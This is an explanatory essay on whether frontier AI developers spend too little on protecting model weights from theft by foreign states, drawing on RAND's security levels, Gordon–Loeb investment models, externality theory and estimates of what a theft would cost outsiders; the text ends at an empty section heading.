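# The market-failure case that AI companies underinvest in security against nation-state attackers

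## Stolen model weights and the case for market failure

Advocates of the market-failure case argue, mainly on economic grounds, that companies training the most capable AI models, left to their own commercial judgement, spend too little on keeping foreign governments from stealing those models. A developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind pays the whole cost of its own defences. If a foreign intelligence service copied its best model, the developer would suffer part of the damage, and the rest would fall on people who had no say in how well the company guarded the model. Advocates infer that a developer acting sensibly in its own interest will buy less protection than society as a whole would want.

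### Why one copy is enough

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Training gradually adjusts billions of them until the model performs well, and the final weights hold nearly everything the model can do. They are stored as a file. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American nonprofit research organisation RAND, put the leading models of the time in the terabytes. The study also supplies much of the vocabulary of this debate.

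Producing a model's weights costs far more than using them. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, not including the research behind them. Running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Besides the weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, which is harder to keep secret than the weights are. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced models, therefore calls possession of the weights functionally equivalent to having trained the model, without the cost of training it.

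A thief also escapes the developer's supervision, and the developer cannot recall the stolen copy. A company that serves its model over the internet can watch for misuse, cut off a customer and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned review of the evidence on AI risks, points out that someone holding stolen weights could remove the safeguards and would face none of the reputational, legal or commercial pressures that restrain the developer.

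Stolen weights do not teach the thief how to build the next model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, conceded in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that GPT-4's weights would not help China much without the underlying recipe. He was worried about the theft of a later model that could do AI research by itself. The recipe is a separate target. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, such know-how sits in source code, documents and people's heads, and a brief conversation can give some of it away. Distillation, which means training a new model on another model's outputs, copies some abilities without taking the weights. US agencies accuse China-based companies of doing this, according to Townsend's *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026).

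### State attackers and other thieves

Possible thieves include amateur hackers, criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees, and the intelligence and military services of states. Criminal gangs generally want a return on their effort, so making theft difficult will often deter them. States are harder to deter this way.

Part of the difference is money. RAND reports that the US Department of Defense set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, that North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million, and that a director of the FBI implied China has more than 175,000 hackers. These numbers are rough, and the last two come from people with reason to stress the danger, but they far exceed what any gang has. Such spending also affects how to judge defences, because security people often rate a system by what it would cost to break into. A state has already paid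 for its tools and staff and reuses them, so one more operation costs it far less than the full price of building the capability.

Most intrusions by capable, persistent attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. Criminals rely on known software flaws, stolen passwords and trickery, while states also exploit flaws that the software's maker has not found yet, tamper with suppliers, bribe and extort staff, and physically enter facilities. RAND catalogued 38 attack methods and judged eight of them feasible for capable states but out of reach for criminals and insiders.

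Developers know they are targets. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and walls off parts of its offices, and that Anthropic has recruited people from US intelligence to monitor its own staff. Anthropic disclosed in the filing for its share offering that people "seeking employment under false identities" had targeted the company.

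### The public record

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a leading developer's closed weights, by a state or anyone else, as of December 2025, and press coverage up to early December 2026 does not appear to have added one. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, summarises a *Financial Times* investigation published on 4 December and still treats theft as hypothetical, describing the danger as what might follow if someone stole the models.

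RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and perhaps a second, of a model that was then among the best in the world. It cites press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Neither is a known case of state espionage. Leading AI companies have also suffered other kinds of security breaches, and Bengio and colleagues cite the infiltration of Microsoft's email systems as an example.

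The lack of a publicly known theft offers little reassurance, because copying a file leaves the original in place, and many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. But the secrecy of such operations is not evidence that one has succeeded here. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes, supposed that China was getting "nightly downloads" of all American AI research and code. He called this his own assumption, and the public record does not confirm it. The economic argument depends on some probability of theft, which for now has to be estimated from judgements about attackers and defences because there are no known cases to count.

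### RAND's five security levels

The usual way to describe a developer's protection is RAND's scale of five security levels, written SL1 to SL5. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker that a system at that level should stop:

- **SL1:** amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and people who spray untargeted attacks across the internet.
- **SL2:** professional hackers who make a moderate or opportunistic effort.
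- **SL3:** cybercrime syndicates, industrial espionage outfits and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
- **SL4:** the standard operations of leading state services, of a kind the top nations can mount more than 100 times a year.
- **SL5:** the handful of operations to which the world's most capable states give top priority.

The definition of SL5 is more cautious than those of the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system is one that someone "could plausibly" claim can do so. In 2024, RAND thought that SL5 was not achievable at the time and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. The press accounts of December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, but Anthropic disputes the basis for that rating.

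The 32 experts whom RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Either view, if right, would weaken the market-failure case. If SL3 is enough, developers near that level have little more to invest in. If no system can seriously hinder such an operation, developers are not making a mistake by declining to spend more on trying to stop one.

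The levels on RAND's scale match defences to attackers. They "do not, in and of themselves, imply what security outcomes are required," so the scale does not make SL5 a requirement. Whether a given defence is worth its price is a separate, economic question.

### Market failure, externality and underinvestment

A market failure occurs when people and firms each choose sensibly for themselves, but nobody has sufficient reason to make a feasible change whose benefits would exceed its costs. One common cause is an externality, a harm or benefit that one party's choice brings to others who have no say in it and are neither compensated nor charged for it. Factory smoke is the textbook example. Here the externality is the harm that a stolen model would do to people other than the developer.

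*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that theft can threaten both a developer's business and a country's competitiveness. The private optimum is the level of security spending that minimises the sum of that spending and the developer's own expected losses. The social optimum is the level that minimises the sum of that spending and everyone's expected losses. Underinvestment means spending below the social optimum.

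An example with invented numbers shows the difference between underinvestment and imperfect security. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $2 billion and everyone else $8 billion, and a new safeguard costing $50 million a year would lower the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point. The safeguard is worth $20 million a year to the developer (1% of $2 billion), so the developer declines it. But it is worth $100 million a year to society as a whole (1% of $10 billion), so going without it is underinvestment, with an expected net loss to society of $50 million a year. Now suppose a second safeguard would lower the chance by another percentage point for $300 million a year. That is more than it is worth, even to society. A developer that installed only the first safeguard could therefore be spending the right amount, even though a determined state might still steal its weights.

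So proof that a state could break in does not prove underinvestment, and not every shortfall comes from weak incentives. Bengio and colleagues note that private companies may lack the resources or information to protect themselves alone. Classified intelligence about attackers is the obvious example. A fine or a subsidy does much less for a company that cannot obtain a defence at any price than for one that could buy it but finds it unprofitable.

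### The argument in five premises

With these terms the case comes down to five claims:

1. If a foreign state stole the weights of a leading model, people outside the developer would lose a great deal.
2. The developer's own expected loss, which is the chance of theft multiplied by what the theft would cost it, is too small to make it buy the protection that the total loss justifies.
3. Rivalry between developers, and their dependence on one another and on suppliers such as cloud companies, lower spending further.
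4. The protection that developers actually have is below the social optimum, and not merely below perfection.
5. At least one remedy, whether liability, insurance, regulation or public provision, costs less than the failure it would correct.

Premise 2 takes the form it does because harm to outsiders does not automatically lead to underinvestment. A developer with enough to lose might buy every worthwhile safeguard out of self-interest, in which case even enormous harm to others would not change how much it should spend. The claim about rivalry describes something that makes the problem worse, but the basic argument does not depend on it. The claim about actual protection is the hardest to establish because it requires estimating what the next safeguard would cost and achieve, and a security rating includes neither estimate. Someone could also accept that the market fails and still oppose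 every proposed intervention, if each would do more harm by slowing research or misdirecting spending than it would prevent.

### Advocates and doubters

Aschenbrenner makes nearly this case, calling security a "tragedy of the commons". He argues that measures that slow research by 10% may hurt one developer against its rivals, but the country does better if all developers accept the delay, because keeping 90% of the pace as a national lead is better than having everything stolen. This comparison favours his argument by assuming that strict measures stop all theft and lax ones stop none. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, sees a mismatch between what developers say about risk and what they spend on cybersecurity, and by Faisal's account thinks they could do much more and should be required to. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group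 working towards SL5, asks for incentives such as cheaper electricity for companies that reach the higher levels, while Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, wants a national programme. Critics mostly dispute particular premises. Some argue that strict security would slow American developers too much to be worthwhile, and others that the United States would stay ahead even if weights leaked; Aschenbrenner reports both objections and rejects them. Some people who want more security also worry about lost productivity. Thiergart expects that the extreme compartmentalisation of information usual in secret government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity to a prohibitive degree, and RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures likely to do the most harm to productivity and collaboration.

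## How much security a firm buys and how much society needs

Whether a developer spends too little depends on how quickly the risk of theft falls as spending rises. The two safeguards in the earlier example each had a known price and effect, but a real developer can spend almost any amount, and each additional million dollars usually achieves less than the last. The standard model of how much a sensible firm spends comes from *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002). It was built for ordinary commercial data, and some of its assumptions fit weight theft badly, but we can use it to calculate both the private optimum and the social optimum.

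### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb consider one firm with one thing to protect, such as a customer list or a strategic plan, over a single period. They use four quantities:

- *v*, the vulnerability, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security.
- *L* is the firm's loss from a breach, multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks in the first place.
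- *z* is the firm's extra spending on security.
- *S*(*z*, *v*), the breach function, is the probability that an attack succeeds once the firm has spent *z*.

In Gordon and Loeb's model, a firm's security spending makes attacks less likely to succeed but does not change how often they occur. Gordon and Loeb also assume that each extra dollar lowers the probability of a breach by less than the dollar before, and that no finite sum brings it to zero.

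With no extra spending the firm expects to lose *vL*. After spending *z* it expects to lose *S*(*z*, *v*)*L*, so the net benefit of the spending is

[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*

The firm chooses the *z* that makes this as large as possible. The same *z* minimises its expected loss plus its spending, so it is the private optimum. The firm should keep spending while the next dollar lowers its expected loss by more than a dollar, and it should stop at the amount *z*\* where

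−*S*<sub>z</sub>(*z*\*, *v*)*L* = 1

Here *S*<sub>z</sub> is the change in the breach probability per extra dollar. The minus sign is there because *S*<sub>z</sub> is negative. The left side is what the last dollar saves, and the right side is the dollar itself. A larger *L* means a larger *z*\*. If even the first dollar saves less than a dollar, the firm should buy no security.

Calculating the optimal amount requires a formula for *S*. Gordon and Loeb analyzed two families of formulas. In the first, *S* = *v*/(α*z* + 1)<sup>β</sup>, where α and β measure how much protection a dollar buys (β is at least 1). In the second, *S* = *v*<sup>α*z*+1</sup>, which makes very vulnerable information extremely expensive to protect. They proved that in both families optimal spending never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss *vL*. It is often much less. In the first family with β = 1, for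 instance, it never exceeds 25%.

The second family also implies that a firm should sometimes spend nothing on protecting its most vulnerable information, because the money would hardly change the chance of a breach. With α = 0.00001 and *L* = $400,000, Gordon and Loeb calculate that spending pays only if the vulnerability lies between about 10% and 70%. Their example is a firm planning to sell a business unit, where so many people know of the plan that watching them all would cost too much. Someone who thinks that weights are nearly defenceless against a state could make the same argument against protecting them. But the range depends on how much is at stake. If *L* is ten times larger, spending pays between roughly 0.5% and 97%. So a developer that counts only its own losses could reasonably forgo a defence that would be worth buying if it counted everyone's.

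### The 37% ceiling

People sometimes quote the 37% figure as a general rule. Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, proved it for every log-convex breach function, meaning one where each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before. Lelarge motivates this condition with a firm choosing among independent protections. If one filter stops half of all attacks and a second stops half of what is left, a quarter get through. A firm that buys the best-value protections first will see the percentage reduction per dollar fall as it buys more.

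The proof is short. Let *R* be the expected loss that remains at the optimum. The last dollar lowers the expected loss by exactly one dollar, so it removes a fraction 1/*R* of what remains. Every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction. Taking away all *z*\* dollars would therefore multiply the remaining loss by at least *e*<sup>*z*\*/*R*</sup>, which means that

*vL* ≥ *R e*<sup>*z*\*/*R*</sup>, and so *z*\*/(*vL*) ≤ (*z*\*/*R*) *e*<sup>−*z*\*/*R*</sup>

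The right-hand side has the form *x e*<sup>−*x*</sup>, which reaches its maximum of 1/*e* only at *x* = 1, when the firm's spending equals its remaining expected loss.

In 2006 Willemson showed, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, that the ceiling does not hold for all breach functions that meet Gordon and Loeb's assumptions, a question they had left open. The counterexample starts from a threat that a firm can remove completely by spending an amount *b*, with *S* = *v*(1 − *z*/*b*)<sup>*k*</sup> up to that point. As *k* falls towards 2, the best amount to spend can approach 50% of the expected loss, and a small adjustment to the curve brings it within Gordon and Loeb's original conditions. Without a technical smoothness requirement, *k* can fall towards 1 and the best amount can approach 100%. Each dollar then reduces the probability of a breach by nearly as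 much as the one before, so if it is worth spending anything, it is worth spending almost all of *b*.

Willemson credits Kjell Hausken with the first counterexamples, which depart further from the original model. As Ebel and Mitra (2023) explain in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, Hausken assumed that the return on spending rises at first and falls later, as it would if early measures did little until the firm added others. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later guide to using the model, acknowledges that the 37% rule can fail when Lelarge's assumptions don't hold.

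The ceiling is of limited use for weight theft even where it holds. It is a maximum, so a developer that spends 5% of its expected loss may be spending the right amount. Protections against a state also often depend on each other. Encrypting the weights in storage achieves little if an attacker can use an administrator's stolen password to read them in use, and a firm that fixes only one of these weaknesses may gain almost no security. This dependence is closer to Hausken's case than to Lelarge's.

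### Adding everyone else's losses

The firm in Gordon and Loeb's model ignores harm to outsiders. In 2015, with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, they extended the model to include it by replacing the firm's loss with the sum of the firm's loss and everyone else's. Solving the same problem again gives the socially optimal level of spending. This is higher than the firm's own optimum as long as the firm would buy some security and more spending would still lower the risk, because the next dollar of spending would also reduce outsiders' losses. The US president's Council of Economic Advisers made the same point about companies in general in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), writing that such externalities "may lead to rational underinvestment in cybersecurity by the private sector".

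An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that a state is certain to try to steal a developer's weights, and that the attempt has a 20% chance of success if the developer spends nothing more. Let the breach function be *S* = 0.2/(0.01*z* + 1), with *z* in millions of dollars, so that the first $100 million halves the risk. A theft would cost the developer $10 billion and outsiders $90 billion. For a function of this shape the best amount to spend is

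*z*\* = (√(*v*α*L*) − 1)/α

If *L* is 10,000 (also in millions), *v*α*L* is 20, its square root is about 4.47, and the developer spends about $347 million. If *L* is 100,000, *v*α*L* is 200, and the developer spends about $1,314 million.

| | Developer's choice | Social optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Security spending | $347 million | $1,314 million |
| Chance of theft | 4.5% | 1.4% |
| Developer's expected loss | $447 million | $141 million |
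| Outsiders' expected loss | $4,025 million | $1,273 million |
| Total expected cost to society | $4,819 million | $2,728 million |

Stopping at $347 million is best for the developer, because the last million it spends on security saves it exactly $1 million and another million would save it slightly less. But that last million also saves outsiders $9 million, which the developer has no reason to count. In this example, underinvestment costs society about $2.1 billion.

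The socially optimal level of spending is less than four times what is optimal for the developer, even though the total loss is ten times the developer's own, because each additional dollar reduces the risk by less. At the social optimum, there is still a 1.4% chance of losing $100 billion. Cutting that risk to 0.5% would require spending $3.9 billion, which is more than the spending and expected loss at the optimum combined.

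### When an outside loss changes nothing

A large external loss does not always mean that the firm should behave differently. *Externality* (Buchanan and Stubblebine, 1962) calls an externality Pareto-relevant when a change in the activity could make someone better off and nobody worse off. In practice, the people affected must gain enough from the change to pay for it. The $90 billion external loss in the example meets this condition. Moving to the social optimum would cost the developer a net $660 million or so and save outsiders about $2.75 billion, so any payment between those two sums would leave both sides better off.

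An externality can fail the test because the person causing it already does what others want. The economics blog Knowledge Problem (2007) gives the example of Alex, whose flu shot protects other people. If Alex would get the shot anyway for his own sake, paying him to get it only transfers money to him. An externality can also fail because the change would cost more than it is worth. The blog Offsetting Behaviour (2012) describes a T-shirt that bothers an onlooker by $20 but would cost the wearer $100 to change, so it is efficient for the wearer to keep it on.

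Both cases can arise with weight theft when a defence is all-or-nothing. Suppose the only defence that works against states is a purpose-built secure facility, which costs $5 billion and cuts the risk of theft from 20% to 2%, and a partial version gives no protection. A firm with $10 billion at stake would reduce its expected loss by $1.8 billion (18% of $10 billion), so it won't buy the facility, however much outsiders would lose from a theft. But a firm with $100 billion at stake would reduce its expected loss by $18 billion, so it will buy the facility even if outsiders would lose nothing.

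The externality doesn't change what the second firm should do, because it is already doing all that outsiders could ask, even if they stood to lose a trillion dollars. For the first firm, the answer depends on how much outsiders would lose. The facility is worth its price to society once the total loss exceeds about $27.8 billion ($5 billion divided by 18%). The firm is therefore right to refuse it if outsiders would lose $5 billion, but refusing is a market failure if they would lose $90 billion.

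The second firm's result depends on the all-or-nothing assumption. Under the smooth breach function used earlier, a firm with $100 billion of its own at stake would spend $1,314 million. If outsiders stood to lose another $900 billion, the social optimum would be about $4,370 million, so the firm would still underinvest. A large private loss therefore does not by itself show that a developer's self-interest is enough. The next defence beyond those the developer would buy for itself must also achieve very little or cost too much.

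Fixed costs produce a similar jump. Gordon and Loeb assume that a firm already has some security staff and systems, so any extra dollar reduces risk immediately. In the smooth example, the developer's best choice leaves it about $1.2 billion better off than spending nothing. If it had to pay $2 billion for a new building before any other measure worked, the building would cost more than that gain, so the developer would buy nothing and the risk would stay at 20%. Society would still be better off with the building and the $1,314 million of measures to go in it.

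Outsiders who would benefit from better security could offer to pay the developer for it. Haddock (2003), in *Irrelevant Internalities, Irrelevant Externalities, and Irrelevant Anxieties*, argues that a surprising number of externalities are resolved this way, because a few parties with a lot to gain can make a deal that solves the problem for everyone. According to Marciano (2010), in *Why markets do not fail. Buchanan on voluntary cooperation and externalities*, Buchanan was optimistic about such deals because he thought people are generally willing to pay for benefits they receive. The economist Richard Musgrave considered this unrealistic, since people would rather let others pay. Musgrave's view looks more plausible for weight theft, where the potential victims may number in the millions and few of them could tell whether the developer had lowered the risk. A large state could easily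 afford to pay the $660 million on their behalf, but that would be public provision rather than a private deal.

### Attackers who respond to defences

Gordon and Loeb treat the threat as fixed. A foreign intelligence service can instead try again after a failure, or put more people on the job. Ebel and Mitra add an attacker who makes this choice, using a model of weapons deployment that reportedly goes back to work at RAND around 1951. The defender moves first and sets *s*, the chance that any single attempt succeeds. The attacker observes *s* and decides how many attempts, *y*, to make. Each attempt costs *c*, and a success is worth *G*. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*y*</sup>, so the attacker chooses *y* to maximise

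*G*[1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*y*</sup>] − *cy*

Once *s* falls to 1 − *e*<sup>−*c*/*G*</sup>, which is approximately *c*/*G* when *c* is small relative to *G*, even one attempt costs more than its expected gain, and the attacker gives up. Ebel and Mitra call the spending needed to reach this point the price of deterrence. Spending less can provoke more attacks. In their illustration, the attacker responds to the first improvements by making more attempts, and cuts back only when the defences are strong enough that further attempts aren't worth their cost.

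The defender then has three kinds of sensible choice, which Ebel and Mitra label "all in" (spend enough to deter the attacker), "some" and "none". A small change in the initial vulnerability can change which is best. They find that the Gordon–Loeb model generally recommends spending too little, and that a rational defender may spend nearly as much as the whole loss.

Their model greatly changes the earlier example. Suppose the same breach function gives the chance of success for each attempt, a successful theft is worth $10 billion to the state, and each attempt costs it $10 million (again, these numbers are invented). The $347 million the developer would have spent leaves a 98% chance that some attempt succeeds, and even $1,314 million leaves a 93% chance. Deterrence requires a success rate of about 0.1% per attempt, which costs about $19.9 billion. The developer would rather accept an almost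 certain loss of $10 billion, so it buys no security. Society has $100 billion at stake and would pay for deterrence, so the developer underinvests by nearly $20 billion.

But if each attempt costs the state only $1 million, the cost of deterrence rises to about $200 billion. That is more than the total loss, so society's best choice is also to buy no security, and the firm is not underinvesting. Cheap attempts are plausible, since states reuse their tools and staff. Adaptive attackers can therefore make the market-failure case much stronger or eliminate it, depending on what an attempt costs relative to the prize.

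The model probably overstates how much persistence helps an attacker. In the model, the defender learns nothing from a failed attempt, but in practice a failure may expose a secret software flaw, an agent inside the company or the whole operation. Defences that detect intruders lower each attempt's chance of success and also raise its cost, and Willemson had already listed the attacker's costs among the original model's omissions. A state also may not weigh costs against gains as a business would. For a top-priority operation, the state's budget may matter less than whether the operation is possible at all.

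### Probabilities that nobody knows

To use any of these formulas, a developer needs to know how likely a theft is and how much each dollar spent on security lowers that likelihood. Gordon and Loeb say there is no simple procedure for finding the probabilities. Willemson adds that there is no reason to think either of Gordon and Loeb's two families of breach functions describes a real system. A bank can look at past cases of card fraud, but there is no such record of states stealing model weights.

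The consequences of being wrong are easiest to see by changing one assumption at a time in the smooth example, without the adaptive attacker:

| Assumption | Developer spends | Social optimum | Cost to society of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before (20% initial risk) | $347 million | $1,314 million | $2.1 billion |
| 5% initial risk | $124 million | $607 million | $1.0 billion |
| 50% initial risk | $607 million | $2,136 million | $3.3 billion |
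| Each dollar ten times as effective (α = 0.1) | $131 million | $437 million | $0.7 billion |
| Each dollar a tenth as effective (α = 0.001) | $414 million | $3,472 million | $6.6 billion |

The developer spends too little in every row, but the cost of the shortfall varies about tenfold. Spending $607 million is socially optimal if the initial risk is 5%, but it is also what an underinvesting developer would spend if the risk is 50%. An outsider who knew a developer's exact security budget and both losses therefore could not tell whether the developer was spending enough without also knowing the initial risk.

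The developer may not know its initial risk. If it thinks the risk is 5% when it is really 20%, it will spend $124 million on security instead of $347 million. Making it pay for outsiders' losses would not correct the part of the shortfall that comes from bad information.

Gordon and Loeb also assume a risk-neutral firm, meaning one that cares only about the average outcome and is indifferent between a sure loss of $1 million and a 1% chance of losing $100 million. They consider this unrealistic for catastrophes and state that the model is "not intended to cover protection of national/public assets", which frontier model weights may well be. If society is willing to pay extra to avoid a disaster, the best amount to spend is higher than the formula gives, and the $1,314 million in the example is too low. This correction favours the advocates, but its size can't be calculated from the model.

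### Security that slows research

Gordon and Loeb mention a computer buried in concrete thirty feet underground, where its information is perfectly safe but unusable. Their *z* covers only money spent on security, but many measures that would hinder a state also slow a developer's own researchers, by limiting who can see the weights or requiring a second person to approve routine work.

Delayed research effectively raises the price of security. Suppose that in the smooth example each dollar spent on safeguards also costs the developer $2 in delayed research, for a total of $3. The developer then cuts its spending on safeguards from $347 million to about $158 million, and the chance of theft rises from 4.5% to 7.7%.

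Whether society should want a similar cut depends on who else loses from the delay. If customers move to a rival with an equally good model, the rival gains much of what the developer loses. The delay then costs society less than it costs the developer, and the gap between the private and social optimum widens. But faster research may also bring benefits that the developer cannot charge for, such as new medicines or, as some critics argue, a national lead over foreign competitors. Just as it ignores outsiders' losses from theft, the developer ignores these benefits when it decides how careful to be, which pushes it towards too much security.

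The two effects can cancel out. In the example, society loses ten times as much from a theft as the developer does. If each dollar of safeguards also costs society ten times as much as it costs the developer, or $30, the socially optimal spending is $158 million, which is what the developer chooses anyway despite the $90 billion externality. If the cost to society is above $30, the developer buys too much security. Guards, background checks and tamper-resistant hardware are unlikely to cost society that much because they slow researchers very little. Such a high cost is more plausible for the extreme compartmentalisation that worries Thiergart.

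## What outsiders would lose if a state stole a model

The earlier examples assumed that a theft would cost outsiders $8 billion or $90 billion, but nobody has measured the real figure. The first premise is that it is large. Whether it is depends on what the thief does with the model, how long the model stays better than anything the thief could get by other means, and whose losses are counted.

### Harms and transfers

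The clearest harm comes from a state using a stolen model against people in other countries. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, argues that a stolen model could help Chinese hackers write malware that evades detection and find unpatched software flaws. CNAS, a Washington think tank, expects in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that more capable Chinese models will speed up the operations of groups such as Volt Typhoon, which has already gained access to critical American infrastructure to prepare for later attacks. If such an attack cuts off a city's electricity, most of the people who suffer will have no connection with the developer, so their loss is an externality.

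Criminals and terrorists could also misuse a stolen model without its safeguards. This harm is less certain because they would get the model only if the state shared it or it leaked again, and a state that steals a model secretly has good reason to keep the copy to itself.

Theft would also weaken export controls. The United States and some of its allies restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, at a cost to their own companies, to delay China's AI development. The controls have an effect. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V4 model late after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. A state that stole a model's weights would get the result of a training run that it may not have had the chips to carry out. But this loss overlaps with the military one, because much of the point of the delay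 is to hold back military and intelligence uses. An estimate that adds the lost value of the controls to the damage from those uses counts some harm twice.

Theft could also do harm by making AI developers race faster. A thief could use a stolen model to speed up its own AI research, and the developers it catches up with might cut back on safety testing to stay ahead. Anyone a hastily built model might harm would bear part of that risk.

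Some of the cost attributed to theft is only a transfer. If a Chinese company uses a stolen model to undercut its American rivals, they lose sales, the Chinese company gains them, and customers pay less. Economists call an effect that works only through prices a pecuniary externality, and it does not by itself make a market inefficient. Theft also doesn't undo research that a developer has already paid for. It does cause a real loss if developers expect lower profits and therefore invest less in future models. The robbed developer's own lost sales are a private loss, so they don't count toward what outsiders lose.

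### Whose losses count

The total effect on outsiders can be a loss when counted nationally and a gain when counted globally, or the reverse. The figures below are invented, in billions of dollars, and exclude the loss to the developer whose model was stolen.

| Effect of the theft | Developer's country | Thief's country | Other countries | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profits move between other companies | −20 | +15 | 0 | −5 |
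| Customers pay less | 0 | 0 | +10 | +10 |
| The thief avoids repeating research | 0 | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| Cyberattacks | −5 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Total | −25 | +25 | +10 | +10 |

The developer's country loses $25 billion, but the world gains $10 billion overall. If the cyberattacks did $40 billion of damage instead of $5 billion, the world would lose $25 billion. The world loses overall once the attacks do more than $15 billion of damage.

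An American regulator would normally look at the first column of figures, perhaps adding the losses of allies. Economists usually define the social optimum by everyone's losses, which raises the question of whether a thief's gains count too. Many people would say they shouldn't. The two countries also disagree about what counts as a loss. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the American campaign against distillation as a new round of technology controls that reveals unease about China's progress. On that view, much of what the US government calls a loss is ordinary competition.

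Destructive attacks, misuse by criminals and accidents with hastily built models are losses on either count. The first premise is stronger when it relies on these losses than on national competitiveness.

### How long a stolen model stays ahead

A stolen model gives the thief little advantage once its own models are as good. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

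This average measures the time between a Chinese model and the earlier American model it matched. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) distinguishes this backward-looking gap from the forward-looking gap, the time a laggard will need to reach today's best model. The forward-looking gap determines how long a model stolen today would keep its edge, and nobody can observe it in advance. It could be much longer than seven months if the laggard runs short of chips.

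Public comparisons also measure the lead from the date a developer releases a model. The Cipher Brief expresses more concern about models that developers are still testing or use only internally. A thief who took a model three months before its release would have a lead of about ten months instead of seven. Some damage would last longer than the lead. A state that used the model to hide inside a power company's network would still be there after everyone else had an equally good model.

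### Ord's argument about the cost of running a model

Stolen weights are useless without chips to run them on. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that this could make them much less worth stealing. Developers used to improve their models mainly by training larger ones on more data. More recently they have also had models reason at length before answering, which increases the computing power needed for inference (running the trained model) each time someone uses it.

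Ord asks what happens if training stays at about the scale of GPT-4 while inference grows a hundredfold. A thief then saves only the cost of training a GPT-4-sized model, and that cost falls by a factor of about four each year as chips and methods improve. The thief still has to pay for inference, which would be most of the total cost for anyone using the model as widely as companies use today's leading models.

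An appendix gives the arithmetic. Suppose a model has *N* parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), trains on *D* tokens, and then answers *d* questions using *I* tokens each. Leaving out the later stages of training, the computing power it uses over its lifetime is roughly

*ND* + *dNI*

The first term is training and the second is inference, so inference uses more compute than training once *dI* is larger than *D*. For a GPT-4-level model, Ord takes *D* to be about 10 trillion and *I* about 1,000, so inference overtakes training after 10 billion questions. If each answer takes a hundred times as many tokens, that happens after 100 million questions.

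The argument is weaker for an intelligence service, which may need far fewer answers than a company with millions of customers. By the same formula, answering a million questions at 100,000 tokens each takes only about 1% as much computing power as training did, so stealing the model saves the service nearly the whole cost of training and running one. Ord notes that the cost of extra inference depends heavily on how much someone uses the model.

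Tests of hacking ability suggest that many military uses of AI are cheap. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to attack from start to finish. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. GLM-5.2 stalled partway, and the network was easier to attack than a well-guarded company because it had no active defenders. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a case involving real software. GLM-5.2's successor took security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, a price any state could afford.

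A thief short of chips would struggle to put a stolen model to mass use, whether across a whole economy or as thousands of automated researchers. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the Chinese company Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, because it lacked the computing power to serve them. Ord's argument therefore substantially reduces the estimated economic loss but has much less effect on the estimated harm from espionage and cyberattacks, the part of the loss that is most clearly an externality.

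Its main assumption also looks doubtful now. CNAS puts the cost of a large training run at hundreds of millions of dollars and cites a projection of more than $1 billion by 2027, so a thief who avoids that expense saves more than before. Ord also considers whether developers will use extra inference during training, as Google DeepMind did with its Go program AlphaGo Zero. The program used a slow search to find better moves than its neural network would have chosen alone, trained the network to predict those moves, and repeated the process many times. The network eventually played at roughly professional level without any search. Ord is unsure whether this would work for language models. If it did, the weights would contain much of the benefit of the expensive reasoning, and a thief would get that benefit without paying for it.

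### Weights or research secrets

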